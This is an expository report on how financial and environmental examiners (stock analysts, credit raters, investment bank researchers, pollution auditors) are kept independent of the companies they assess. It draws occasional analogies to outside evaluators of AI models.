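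*Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts' reports became more informative after the decision, especially around private contacts that the researchers could observe, such as meetings with a known date. An earlier version of the study, *Implicit Communication and Enforcement of Corporate Disclosure Regulation*, concluded that private disclosure to analysts rose significantly.

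Analysts' reports moved prices less after the SEC restricted private disclosure, and carried more information after a court made the restriction harder to enforce. An unrelated event might explain one of these changes, but unrelated events are less likely to explain both. The court case also revealed a weakness in the rule. A manager can convey a lot through tone and emphasis without stating a new fact, and a regulator who was not in the room would struggle to prove that this had happened.

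### What companies still do in private

Companies rarely let researchers see records of their private contacts. For *Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts*, Soltes (2013) persuaded a large company on the New York Stock Exchange to log all of its contacts with analysts from November 2010 to October 2011. The company logged 75 contacts, 85% of which were phone calls. Only 21% of the contacts appeared in any public record. Analysts spoke privately to 15 people from the company, including the heads of regional divisions and the chief risk officer, but could question only four on the public earnings calls.

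The company also had an internal policy that its managers would not travel with analysts who rated it unfavourably, join them on tours to meet investors or take part in their events. This is stronger evidence of retaliation than anything researchers can infer from forecasts, though it comes from a single company. None of the analysts had a negative recommendation on the company that year. They may all have thought well of it, but Soltes points out that some may have raised their ratings to neutral to avoid the consequences. Regulation Fair Disclosure doesn't forbid such a policy, because a company discloses nothing by refusing to meet an analyst.

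The calls did not clearly improve the analysts' forecasts. The average error was 3.8% before a private contact and 3.6% in the analyst's next forecast, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Analysts waited 26 days on average before updating, which suggests that they had not usually heard anything urgent. Among those who updated within a week, the error fell from 4.0% to 3.4%, but this result was only borderline significant.

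Analysts had another reason to stay in touch with managers: their clients wanted to meet them. Five analysts arranged seven events with the company during the year, through which 93 investors met its executives one to one. These five averaged 4.6 private contacts each, compared with 1.5 for the other analysts covering the company. Soltes also interviewed four research directors, who together supervised more than 800 analysts. One said written research had become much the same everywhere, while arranging access to companies had "now become central to the business model". An analyst can therefore depend on a company's managers even if they never tell the analyst anything useful.

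Another research director said that analysts who want managers to keep talking to them must avoid embarrassing those managers on public calls and should ask difficult questions in private. The rule lets the public hear these calls, but they may include only the easier questions.

### Conferences hosted by brokerages

Brokerages also hold conferences where company executives give presentations, take questions and meet selected clients. The brokerage's own analyst often leads the sessions and may join the executives for dinner or golf, while analysts from other firms rarely attend. *Access to management and the informativeness of analyst research* (Green, Jame and colleagues, 2014) used 2,749 of these conferences, held by 107 brokerages from 2004 to 2010, to identify which analysts had access.

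Share prices reacted more strongly to hosts' upgrades and downgrades than to other analysts'. Over two days, a host's upgrade raised the price by 1.09 percentage points more, and a host's downgrade lowered it by 1.07 points more. In the three months after a conference, the differences were 1.85 points for upgrades and 1.37 for downgrades. These price changes did not reverse afterwards, so investors don't seem to have overreacted.

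Hosts tend to work for bigger brokerages and win more awards than other analysts, which could explain some of this. After Green and colleagues allowed for such differences, the hosts' advantage shrank to a little over 0.4 points in general and about 0.8 points in the three months after a conference. It was greatest in the first few days after the conference, which is hard to explain unless the hosts learned something there. Their earnings forecasts were also 5% more accurate than other analysts' over those three months.

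These findings contradict a 2012 review by Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson, cited by Green and colleagues, which concluded that the rule had largely removed the benefits of access. They don't show that companies broke the rule, since the hosts may have pieced together minor facts or learned something from how the executives behaved.

It conflicts with Soltes less than it first appears to. The drop from 3.8% to 3.6% in Soltes's data is an improvement of about 5%, similar to the hosts' advantage over other analysts. With only 173 pairs of forecasts from one company, Soltes could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The comparisons aren't identical, however. Some of the improvement Soltes measured may have come from earnings getting easier to predict as the announcement approaches. Also, most of the contacts Soltes studied were phone calls, while conferences let analysts watch executives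 in person.

Many analysts were willing to criticise a company shortly after hosting it. In the three months after a conference, analysts downgraded the companies they had hosted 1,329 times and upgraded them 1,195 times. These figures don't include downgrades that analysts considered but decided against, so they can't rule out that access softened some ratings.

Private meetings with investors are common too. In *What Are We Meeting For?*, Solomon and Soltes (2015) studied one company's records of one-to-one meetings with investors, which continued despite the rule. Green and colleagues cite survey evidence from an earlier version of that work that 97% of chief executives of listed companies met investors privately, on average 46 times a year.

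### The same data for rival credit raters

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. The company that wants the rating usually chooses and pays the agency. In 2009 the SEC tried to counter the resulting pressure on agencies that rate "structured finance products". These securities pay investors from a pool of loans, such as several thousand mortgages. The agencies that rate them resemble AI evaluators more than stock analysts do, because an outsider can't judge the security without detailed data on the loans, which the company that put the deal together controls.

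The SEC's Rule 17g-5 gives rival raters the same data. It works in four steps, which the SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) sets out:

1. A rater that accepts a job adds the deal to a list on a password-protected website.
2. The company arranging the deal promises in writing to run a second protected website.
3. The arranger posts there everything it gives the hired rater, at the same time as it hands it over.
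4. Any other registered rater can use both websites free of charge, after certifying to the SEC that it will use the data only to produce or monitor ratings.

Raters must keep the data confidential. According to DFIN (2023), a financial technology company, a rater may not use an issuer's site more than ten times in a year without producing a rating, and must rate at least 10% of the securities whose data it views. The SEC's first proposal, in 2008, would have let academics and others analyse the data too.

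The SEC hoped that rival rating agencies would publish ratings nobody had paid them for. If an arranger pressed its hired rater for a generous rating, a competitor's lower rating might expose the inflation. In principle, the threat of exposure could discourage inflated ratings even if rivals seldom publish their own, as long as the hired rater thinks someone might be checking.

Very few raters seem to have used the rule to check deals they weren't hired to rate. In 2018 an industry trade group told the SEC that the rule was ineffective, because its members had received very few requests for access from raters they had not hired. The group represented companies that have to run the websites, so it had a reason to play down their value. Outsiders can't easily test the claim, since the SEC keeps raters' certifications confidential, but the SEC didn't dispute it when reporting the comment in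 2019. The SEC kept the rule for American deals and told its staff to look further into whether it was working.

Cost does not seem to have prevented companies from sharing the data. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* estimates that the rule costs the industry about $14.1 million a year, mostly for updating information on existing deals. Divided among the roughly 1,480 new deals each year, the total is about $9,500 per new deal.

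The likelier problem is that a rival has to do all the work of a rating without being paid. Its analysts must study the loans and then monitor them for years, and smaller agencies have few analysts. According to the SEC (2025), KBRA, one of the more successful challengers, had 238 credit analysts and supervisors, while the three largest agencies had 4,413 combined. A small agency will usually assign its analysts to deals that bring in a fee.

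A free rating may not bring in business later, either. Investment funds' guidelines often name the agencies whose ratings they accept, usually the largest ones, so investors may have no use for another agency's opinion. Only five agencies actively rate these products, and all of them want arrangers to hire them for future deals. An agency that published an unwelcome opinion on one deal might also lose the next, which is the same pressure the rule was meant to relieve.

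FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies* notes that some agencies published commentary on each other's ratings without being hired to. Commentary is cheaper to produce than a rating because it can concentrate on one doubtful assumption and the agency doesn't have to keep it up to date. It can warn readers about a rating, but it doesn't give them a second one to compare with the first.

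### When companies can share information equally

Equal disclosure is easiest when the information will soon be public anyway. A company has to report its earnings within weeks, so it loses little by announcing a change early. Loan data is more sensitive, but an arranger can show it to a few registered agencies that promise to keep it confidential. In both cases, giving the same information to another person takes almost no extra effort.

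AI developers have good reasons not to publish an unreleased model or the details of how they train it. More realistically, a developer could give several evaluators the same access under confidentiality agreements, as arrangers do with loan data. The developer could then no longer reward one evaluator with information the others lacked, and the evaluators could check each other's conclusions. But each evaluator would also need computing, weeks of skilled work and time with the developer's staff, which can't be copied as data can. Without money for that work, evaluators might use their equal access as little as the credit raters used theirs.

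## Did separating research from investment banking reduce bias?

Analysts at investment banks used to face pressure both from the companies they covered and from their own bank. A company might stop talking to an analyst after a downgrade, and the bank's dealmakers might push for a kinder report because they wanted the company's business. American regulators concentrated on the second problem. In 2002 and 2003 they barred dealmakers from supervising, paying or punishing analysts, and research at the largest banks seems to have become less biased as a result. But the new rules bound only the analyst's employer, so a company could still stop talking to an analyst.

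### How banks used research to win business

A company that wants to sell shares to the public hires an investment bank to set the price and find buyers. This work, called underwriting, earned banks large fees in the 1990s, while research earned little by itself. A bank competing for the work could promise or hint that its analyst would recommend the shares afterwards. Analysts joined the bankers at sales meetings with the company ("pitches") and helped market the shares to investors on "roadshows". Bankers often had a say in analysts' pay, so an analyst who upset a client could lose a bonus.

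Regulators brought cases against ten banks. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) alleges that bankers had improper influence over research at all ten from about mid-1999 to mid-2001 or later. It also alleges that Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney published fraudulent research, and that two other banks secretly took payments for research. The banks neither admitted nor denied the allegations. According to PBS (2003), investigators relied on internal emails like those that exposed Henry Blodget.

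### The new rules

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after Enron and other companies collapsed in accounting scandals. Section 501 of the Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78o–6*, gave regulators a year to adopt rules protecting analysts. The rules had to limit bankers' power to approve research before publication, and allow only people outside investment banking to supervise analysts and review their pay. They also had to forbid a brokerage and its banking staff from retaliating or threatening to retaliate against an analyst whose unfavourable report might harm the firm's banking business.

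The brokerage industry's own regulator, then called NASD, had adopted a rule on analysts a few months earlier, and the New York Stock Exchange had a similar one. The amended NASD rule, in FINRA's *2711. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, required a committee with no bankers on it to approve each lead analyst's pay at least once a year. The committee could not reward an analyst for helping to win banking business. Bankers could see a draft only to check facts or spot conflicts of interest, and a lawyer or compliance officer had to be included in the discussion.

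NASD later became part of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which replaced the rule in 2015. The current rule, FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, bans bankers from reviewing drafts at all. Its ban on retaliation is wider than the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. It applies to all the firm's employees and to research that could hurt any of the firm's business interests, so a head of share trading cannot punish an analyst for upsetting a large trading client.

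The Global Settlement of April 2003 was stricter, but it applied only to the ten banks and to two more that settled in 2004. The ten agreed to pay $1,387.5 million, including $432.5 million for independent research. Salomon Smith Barney agreed to pay the most, $400 million. Two well-known analysts accepted permanent bans from the industry. Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney also agreed to pay $15 million, and Blodget agreed to pay $4 million.

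According to the SEC's summary of the terms, the banks had to give research and investment banking separate premises, reporting lines, budgets, and legal and compliance staff. An independent monitor would check on each bank after 18 months. The separate budgets were an important addition to the rules on pay, because bankers who cannot influence an analyst's bonus can still put pressure on the whole research department if they control its budget.

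| | Global Settlement (2003) | FINRA Rule 2241 (since 2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | 10 banks, later 12 | All member brokerages, with exemptions for those that do little investment banking |
| Research budget | Senior managers set it without bankers' input | Senior managers set it, excluding those involved in banking |
| Analysts' pay | No direct or indirect link to banking revenue | No reward for particular deals or for contributing to banking business |
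| Contact between bankers and analysts | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Each firm designs its own barriers |
| Choice of companies to cover | Bankers have no role | Bankers' input is limited, and research managers decide |
| Independent research | At least three outside providers for five years | No requirement |

### What is left of the settlement

The banks are now free of the settlement's restrictions. Posner reports that they tried to end all of them in 2010, but the SEC agreed to drop only some. They tried again in 2025, arguing that Rule 2241 had made the rest unnecessary. According to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), it consented on 5 December 2025. NYU's *Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* records that a federal judge granted the request in one of the cases eleven days later. In January 2026, the chief executive of FINRA (2026) wrote that the restrictions were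 always meant to be temporary, and that the remaining rules protect research at more than 250 firms.

The main practical change is that bankers and analysts can talk more freely. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) lists some of the banks' complaints. Under the settlement, a banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, or listen silently while an analyst spoke to a company's managers. The first restriction seems pointless. The second is easier to defend, because an analyst who knows that a banker is listening may go easier on the company.

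The change also weakens the rules on pay. The settlement banned basing analysts' pay even partly on the firm's banking revenue, whereas Rule 2241 requires a research report to disclose such pay, which implies that it is legal. An analyst whose bonus rises with the whole bank's results has less reason to flatter a particular client than an analyst paid by the deal, but still has some.

### The threat the rules left alone

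All these rules protect analysts from people at their own firms. The bans on retaliation in Sarbanes-Oxley and FINRA's rules apply to the brokerage and its staff. FINRA regulates brokerages, so it cannot fine a software company for refusing to speak to an analyst who downgraded its stock.

| Form of pressure | Bankers at the analyst's firm | The company the analyst covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the analyst's pay or dismissing the analyst | Banned | Can only ask the employer to do it |
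| Reading a draft report | Banned | Can check facts, but cannot see the rating |
| Refusing calls, meetings or conference invitations | Banned as retaliation | Legal |
| Ignoring the analyst on earnings calls | Does not arise | Legal |

The rules limit a company's chances to pressure an analyst before a report comes out. A brokerage may send the company parts of a draft for checking, but not the summary, the rating or the price target. If the analysts want to change the rating or target after that, they must justify the change in writing and get approval from the brokerage's lawyers or compliance staff. The old NASD rule let a brokerage tell a company about a new rating the evening before publication, but Rule 2241 removed this permission (WilmerHale, 2015).

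Brokerage research rules would prohibit an arrangement like OpenAI's right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, since a brokerage cannot even show a company its rating in advance.

Rule 2241 also makes it harder for analysts to avoid giving bad news by quietly dropping a company. A brokerage that stops covering a company must tell its clients and, if practicable, publish a final report with a recommendation. If a final report is not practicable, the brokerage must explain why it is stopping coverage.

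More generally, the rule requires brokerages to manage conflicts of interest from analysts' dealings with the companies they cover, and to disclose any other material conflict. A brokerage might therefore have to tell readers that a company had threatened to shut out its analyst. The disclosure would help readers judge the report, but it wouldn't restore the analyst's access to the company's meetings.

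In 2004 the CFA Institute, which sets standards for investment professionals, and the National Investor Relations Institute, whose members handle companies' dealings with investors, published joint guidelines. Under these, companies were not to deny analysts access, or threaten to, in order to influence their research, and analysts were not to threaten bad ratings to get better access. The guidelines were voluntary, and neither body could do much to a company that ignored them.

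Even so, the large company that Soltes studied had a policy of shunning analysts who rated it unfavourably. The survey by Brown and colleagues also suggests that companies were the greater worry a decade after the settlement, since far more analysts expected to lose access after a low recommendation than expected to lose pay. Nobody asked analysts the same questions in the 1990s, so we can't say how much the fear of losing pay had declined.

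The reforms may even have made access to company managers more valuable to analysts. Under Rule 2241, the committee that reviews an analyst's pay must consider ratings from the firm's clients, who value meetings with those managers. An analyst who no longer had to please the bank's dealmakers could therefore still have a financial reason to please the companies they covered.

### What happened to recommendations

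Researchers usually test for banking bias by comparing two groups of analysts who cover the same kinds of company. "Affiliated" analysts work for a bank that has business with the company, such as a recent share sale, and the others work for banks that don't. If the affiliated analysts are more optimistic, pressure from bankers may be the reason. But companies may also hire banks whose analysts already like them, so the gap alone does not prove pressure, and a gap that shrinks when the rules change is better evidence.

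Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that the bias shrank. After the reforms, affiliated analysts were no more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Bankers may have kept some influence, but affiliated analysts also risked losing the company's goodwill, and the reforms did not address that risk.

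Across all analysts, optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative to investors, as one would expect if analysts had become more selective in issuing them. Neutral and pessimistic recommendations became more common and less informative. A sell rating is less surprising when analysts issue them regularly. This second effect was large enough that recommendations as a whole became less informative.

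Some of the drop in optimism may have come from relabelling, because many brokerages switched from five ratings to three at about this time. Suppose a brokerage rates 25 companies "strong buy", 40 "buy", 30 "hold" and 5 "sell". If it merges the top two ratings but moves the 15 weakest "buys" down to "hold", the share of positive ratings falls from 65% to 50%, even though no analyst has changed their mind. The internet crash also gave analysts good reasons to be less optimistic. Neither explains the narrower gap between affiliated analysts and others as easily, because both groups lived through the crash and many brokerages changed their scales.

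A comparison with other countries also suggests that the separation reduced bias. Wu, Wilson and Wu, in *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias*, found that affiliated analysts' optimism fell more in the United States than elsewhere. The crash in technology shares was international, so it should have affected analysts in both places. Their evidence on recommendations made before a deal was more mixed, which is an important exception because a bank has most to gain from a flattering report while it is still trying to win the business.

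### Banks inside and outside the settlement

The most useful evidence on which reform worked comes from *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017), which compares banks that signed the settlement with banks that did not. Bias among affiliated analysts fell substantially at the banks that signed, but Corwin and colleagues found strong evidence of bias at the others both before and after the settlement.

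Sarbanes-Oxley and the NASD rule applied to both groups, so they cannot explain the difference by themselves. The banks in the settlement also had to follow its stricter terms and pay large sums, and their emails were published. Any of these could have changed their behaviour. Corwin and colleagues suggest that the settlement led banks to expect worse consequences from biased research, which is consistent with all three explanations. The sanctioned banks were also among the largest and most closely watched, and might have improved more than smaller banks under any new rule.

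These results are a reason to worry about the SEC's 2025 decision, which leaves the large banks under general rules. An earlier version of those rules does not seem to have removed bias at banks outside the settlement. The current version, Rule 2241, is tougher in some ways, and the large banks have had more than twenty years to get used to separation. But some of the bias could return if the settlement's stricter terms were what reduced it.

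Officials have viewed the general rules more favourably. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the research and concluded that the settlement and the industry rules were together associated with better recommendations. SEC and FINRA officials told GAO that the reforms had worked, but they had helped write or enforce the rules, so their opinion carries less weight than the studies. GAO also recommended that the SEC formally assess whether to turn the settlement's remaining terms into rules for all firms.

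It is less clear how much harm the original bias did. Agrawal and Chen's *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (2008) also found that banking conflicts made analysts too optimistic, especially during the bubble of the late 1990s. But share prices and trading after upgrades and downgrades suggested that investors saw the conflicts and discounted the advice. Share performance in the year after a changed recommendation was also unrelated to the size of the analyst's conflict.

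That finding concerns the market as a whole, where professional investors do much of the trading. A retired teacher who trusted a "buy" rating could lose money even if fund managers knew to discount it. A later study, reported in Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*, found that analysts' top picks improved for institutional investors after the settlement, but not for individuals.

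### Paying for a second opinion

The settlement's independent research was supposed to help those individual investors. For five years, each of the ten banks had to buy research from at least three independent firms and offer it to customers. The bank paid, but an independent consultant had the final say over which research to buy and reported to regulators every year. A research firm therefore did not need to please the bank's dealmakers to keep its contract.

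The $432.5 million came to an average of about $8.7 million a year for each bank. Each bank had to use at least three providers, so the average for each provider was at most $2.9 million a year. This was enough to support a good deal of work, but the money came from a penalty rather than from customers who had decided that the research was worth buying, and it stopped after five years, in 2009. The banks had to advertise the research on account statements and on the first page of their own reports, but customers didn't necessarily read it.

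The finding about top picks concerns the banks' own research, so it does not show whether this part of the settlement worked. A fair test would compare customers who used the independent reports with similar customers who didn't. It would also check whether the independent analysts were right when they disagreed with the banks' analysts. An independent opinion is of limited use if it is less accurate, and the independent firms often had less contact with company managers than the large banks did.

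### The cost of losing a source of money

Banking fees had helped pay for research, and some of that funding was not replaced. Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures* reports that many leading analysts left after the settlement changed their pay. Free Writings' *SEC Consents to Modifications to Global Research Settlement* (2025) reports SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda's argument that the settlement also reduced research on smaller companies.

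After regulators closed off one source of income that depended on pleasing companies, part of the research industry moved to others. IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014) reports that independent research firms grew after the settlement, but so did businesses that arranged meetings with company managers and research sponsored by the companies it covered. A company that sponsors research controls the analyst's income, and a business that arranges meetings needs the company's cooperation.

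European regulators later ended another way of funding research. Fund managers had traditionally paid for it through the commissions on their trades, which came out of their clients' savings, so they had little reason to ask whether the research was any good. From January 2018, a European Union law, MiFID II, made them pay for research separately, either from their own profits or from a research budget charged openly to clients. Many chose to pay for it themselves and bought less. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported in 2019 that research budgets had fallen by about 20 to 30%.

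Fang, Hope and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms*, found that analyst coverage of European companies also fell after the change, but its quality seems to have improved. The remaining analysts' recommendations were more profitable to follow and moved share prices more. Fund managers also did more of their own research. The researchers found some evidence that shares became harder to trade, which would be a cost to all their owners.

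*Should Information Be Sold Separately?* (Guo and Mota, 2021) also found less coverage and better forecasts, partly because less accurate analysts dropped out. The losses were mostly among large companies, not the small and medium-sized ones that politicians were most worried about. This makes the overall harm look smaller, since a company that goes from 25 analysts to 22 still has plenty. But a small company that goes from two to one has lost its second opinion, even if this happened less often than people feared.

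Governments relaxed the rules anyway, starting with smaller companies. In 2022 the EU let fund managers pay for research and trading together again when the research covered companies worth up to €1 billion, and Britain did the same for companies worth up to £200 million. In August 2024 Britain let fund managers do this for companies of any size, provided they set a research budget and regularly check that they are getting value for money. The EU agreed to a similar change later that year, and its member states had to apply it from June 2026.

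These reversals restored some of the funding for research without giving bankers control over it. The money comes from investors, who mostly want accurate research, although those who already own a share may not welcome a downgrade.

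## What changes when the examined company no longer picks or pays the examiner?

Companies usually choose and pay the credit rating agencies that rate their debt, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Auditors of company accounts work on similar terms, as does Accenture at Anthropic. Examiners depend less on the company if someone else chooses or pays them, or if a third party re-checks their work. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India that made all these changes together. Auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the legal limit.

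### Shopping for the kindest rater

A credit rating agency that depends on issuers risks losing their business. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a speech to the US Senate, Franken (2013) explained that a bank that doesn't get the top rating from Moody's can go to Fitch or S&P instead. This practice, which critics call ratings shopping, gives each agency a reason to be generous. Franken quoted an email in which an S&P official wanted to discuss changing the criteria for some property-backed securities "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

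The US Justice Department sued S&P in February 2013 for falsely claiming that its ratings were independent. In its defence, S&P cited a judge in an earlier case who had called such claims "mere puffery", meaning advertising that no reasonable person would rely on. The judge in the new case rejected this argument.

Issuers that shop for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies rate a security and each is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one notch (one step on the rating scale). If the issuer sees all three ratings and publishes only the highest, the published rating will be about 0.85 notches too high on average. Paying the agencies from a neutral fund wouldn't solve this if the issuer could still choose which rating to publish.

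### When S&P began charging issuers

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds but charged different parties. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978 to test whether who paid affected the ratings.

| Period | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | Ratings of the same bond |
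|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 to mid-1974 | Issuers | Investors | Moody's higher on average |
| Mid-1974 to 1978 | Issuers | Issuers | No difference on average |

Changes in the economy cannot easily explain the rise in S&P's ratings, since they should have affected Moody's ratings too. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had become more optimistic in general, or had corrected ratings that were too harsh before 1974, its ratings of other bonds should have risen as well.

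The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. The effect on a typical bond was modest, and payment may not be its only cause, because an issuer that pays an agency can also threaten to stop hiring it.

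The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer-pays, arguing that it produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. Even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This suggests that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but the ratings could still have been too high. If an agency raised every rating by two notches, the order would stay the same and investors would underestimate the risk.

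A different payer may also want a generous rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulators often make institutions hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an institution that wants a high yield without the extra capital has a reason to prefer an agency that rates risky bonds generously.

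### The plan to let a board choose

After the 2008 crisis, Franken and a Republican senator, Roger Wicker, proposed that issuers of structured finance products should no longer choose who gave them their first rating. The Senate passed the proposal in May 2010. According to the text in SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), a new Credit Rating Agency Board, with a majority of investors, would have run the system:

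1. Rating agencies would apply to the board for permission to rate a particular type of product.
2. An issuer would ask the board for a rating instead of approaching an agency.
3. The board would choose an agency by lottery, rotation or a similar method. It could give more work to agencies with better records, but could not consider which agency the issuer preferred.
4. The agency could refuse the job if it explained why in writing. If it accepted, the issuer would pay it a reasonable fee.
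5. The board would evaluate each agency at least once a year, partly by checking how the securities it had rated performed.

Issuers would still have paid for ratings, and could have bought additional ones from any agency they liked.

The final Dodd-Frank Act was weaker. Section 939F required the SEC to study the idea and then set up a system of assigned ratings as it judged "necessary or appropriate". The SEC had to use the senators' version unless it found a better one. DBRS (2011), a smaller rating agency, argued in a letter to the SEC that Section 939F did not require a new system unless the SEC first decided that one was needed.

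The SEC published its study in December 2012, about five months late. SEC staff had reviewed 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. The study compared assigned ratings with changing the rule that gives rival agencies the same data and with finding other ways to pay for ratings, according to the law firm Orrick. It recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. Two months later, Franken complained that the SEC still hadn't proposed a meaningful reform. The SEC (2014) then adopted rules that require stronger internal controls at the agencies and keep sales staff out of ratings work, but it did not set up the board.

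#### The objections

DBRS argued that the board would replace conflicts of interest with new ones. An agency might flatter an issuer to win work on additional ratings, or please the investors on the board to sell them subscriptions. It might also rate American government debt leniently, because the government would oversee the board. Investors on the board might have to choose agencies to rate securities they already owned. The Structured Finance Association (2021), an industry group, was still making the same general objection a decade later.

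Additional ratings seem the most serious problem, because the plan explicitly allowed them. An agency that angered an issuer could still lose the issuer's other business, including ratings of ordinary company bonds. But it could no longer lose the assigned job to a more generous competitor, so the pressure would probably be weaker than under issuer-pays.

DBRS also thought the plan was impractical because only four or five agencies would qualify, and they would have to pay for the board. DBRS cited an estimate by ASF (2011), a trade group, that the board would cost at least $300 million to $400 million to run. Smaller agencies might not be able to afford their share, which would help the three largest. The SEC estimated that those three had issued about 94% of outstanding ratings of structured products. DBRS also warned that a mistake by the board could affect the whole market, and that investors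 might treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement.

The organisations that raised these objections benefited from the existing system, but the agencies did not all agree. Franken reported that an executive from another small agency had spoken at the roundtable in support of rotation as a way to reduce the dominance of the largest three. The board never started work, so nobody knows whether it would have produced better ratings or just different conflicts.

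### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Under the normal system, the factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in its smoke and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The audit system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory, so some auditors were apparently skipping the measurements.

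Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
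2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not where they would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

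Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-measure pollution at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the re-measurements were above it. The auditors had reported 73% of the factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the re-measurements fell in that range. They seem to have invented figures low enough to pass. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

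The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms audited factories under both systems in the same year and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors volunteering for the new system.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think the high readings were genuine.

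The dirtiest factories made almost all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity less than 10% of the time when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits changed factories' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

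Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300. They also warn that the effect could fade over a longer period, for example if the people re-measuring began to collude with auditors.

#### Why the four changes are hard to separate

Every factory under the new system got the first three changes together, so comparing these factories with those under the old system shows only the combined effect. Testing each change separately would have required many more factories.

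The researchers also expected some of the changes to fail if made alone. If auditors received a higher fee but nobody repeated their measurements to check them, they could keep the extra money and still skip the tests. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor might risk a few checks that contradicted its readings, because a reputation for leniency would attract customers. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

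The bonuses began a year after the other changes, so the researchers could estimate their effect separately. Under the new system, reported pollution had been falling as factories cleaned up. When the bonuses began, it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to factories under the old system, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest. But the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, so another change at the start of that year could explain part of the jump.

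The evidence that re-measurement helped by itself is weaker. At factories under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-measured one of their clients, perhaps because they realised that someone could check their other readings too.

Re-measurement works well for pollution because a second laboratory can measure the same chimney a few days later. A second AI evaluator could similarly repeat a test on the same version of a model. But it could not directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so an evaluator who had understated that risk would be harder to catch.

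### Who hires and checks company auditors

American companies still pay their auditors, but managers are no longer supposed to choose them. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's audit committee, made up of directors independent of management, to appoint the auditor, set the fee and oversee the work. An auditor who challenges the finance chief's figures therefore answers to the committee, although its directors may also want to avoid bad news.

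Section 201 of the Act bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. These include:

- bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems
- valuations, actuarial work and internal auditing
- management and recruitment
- investment advice and investment banking
- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit.

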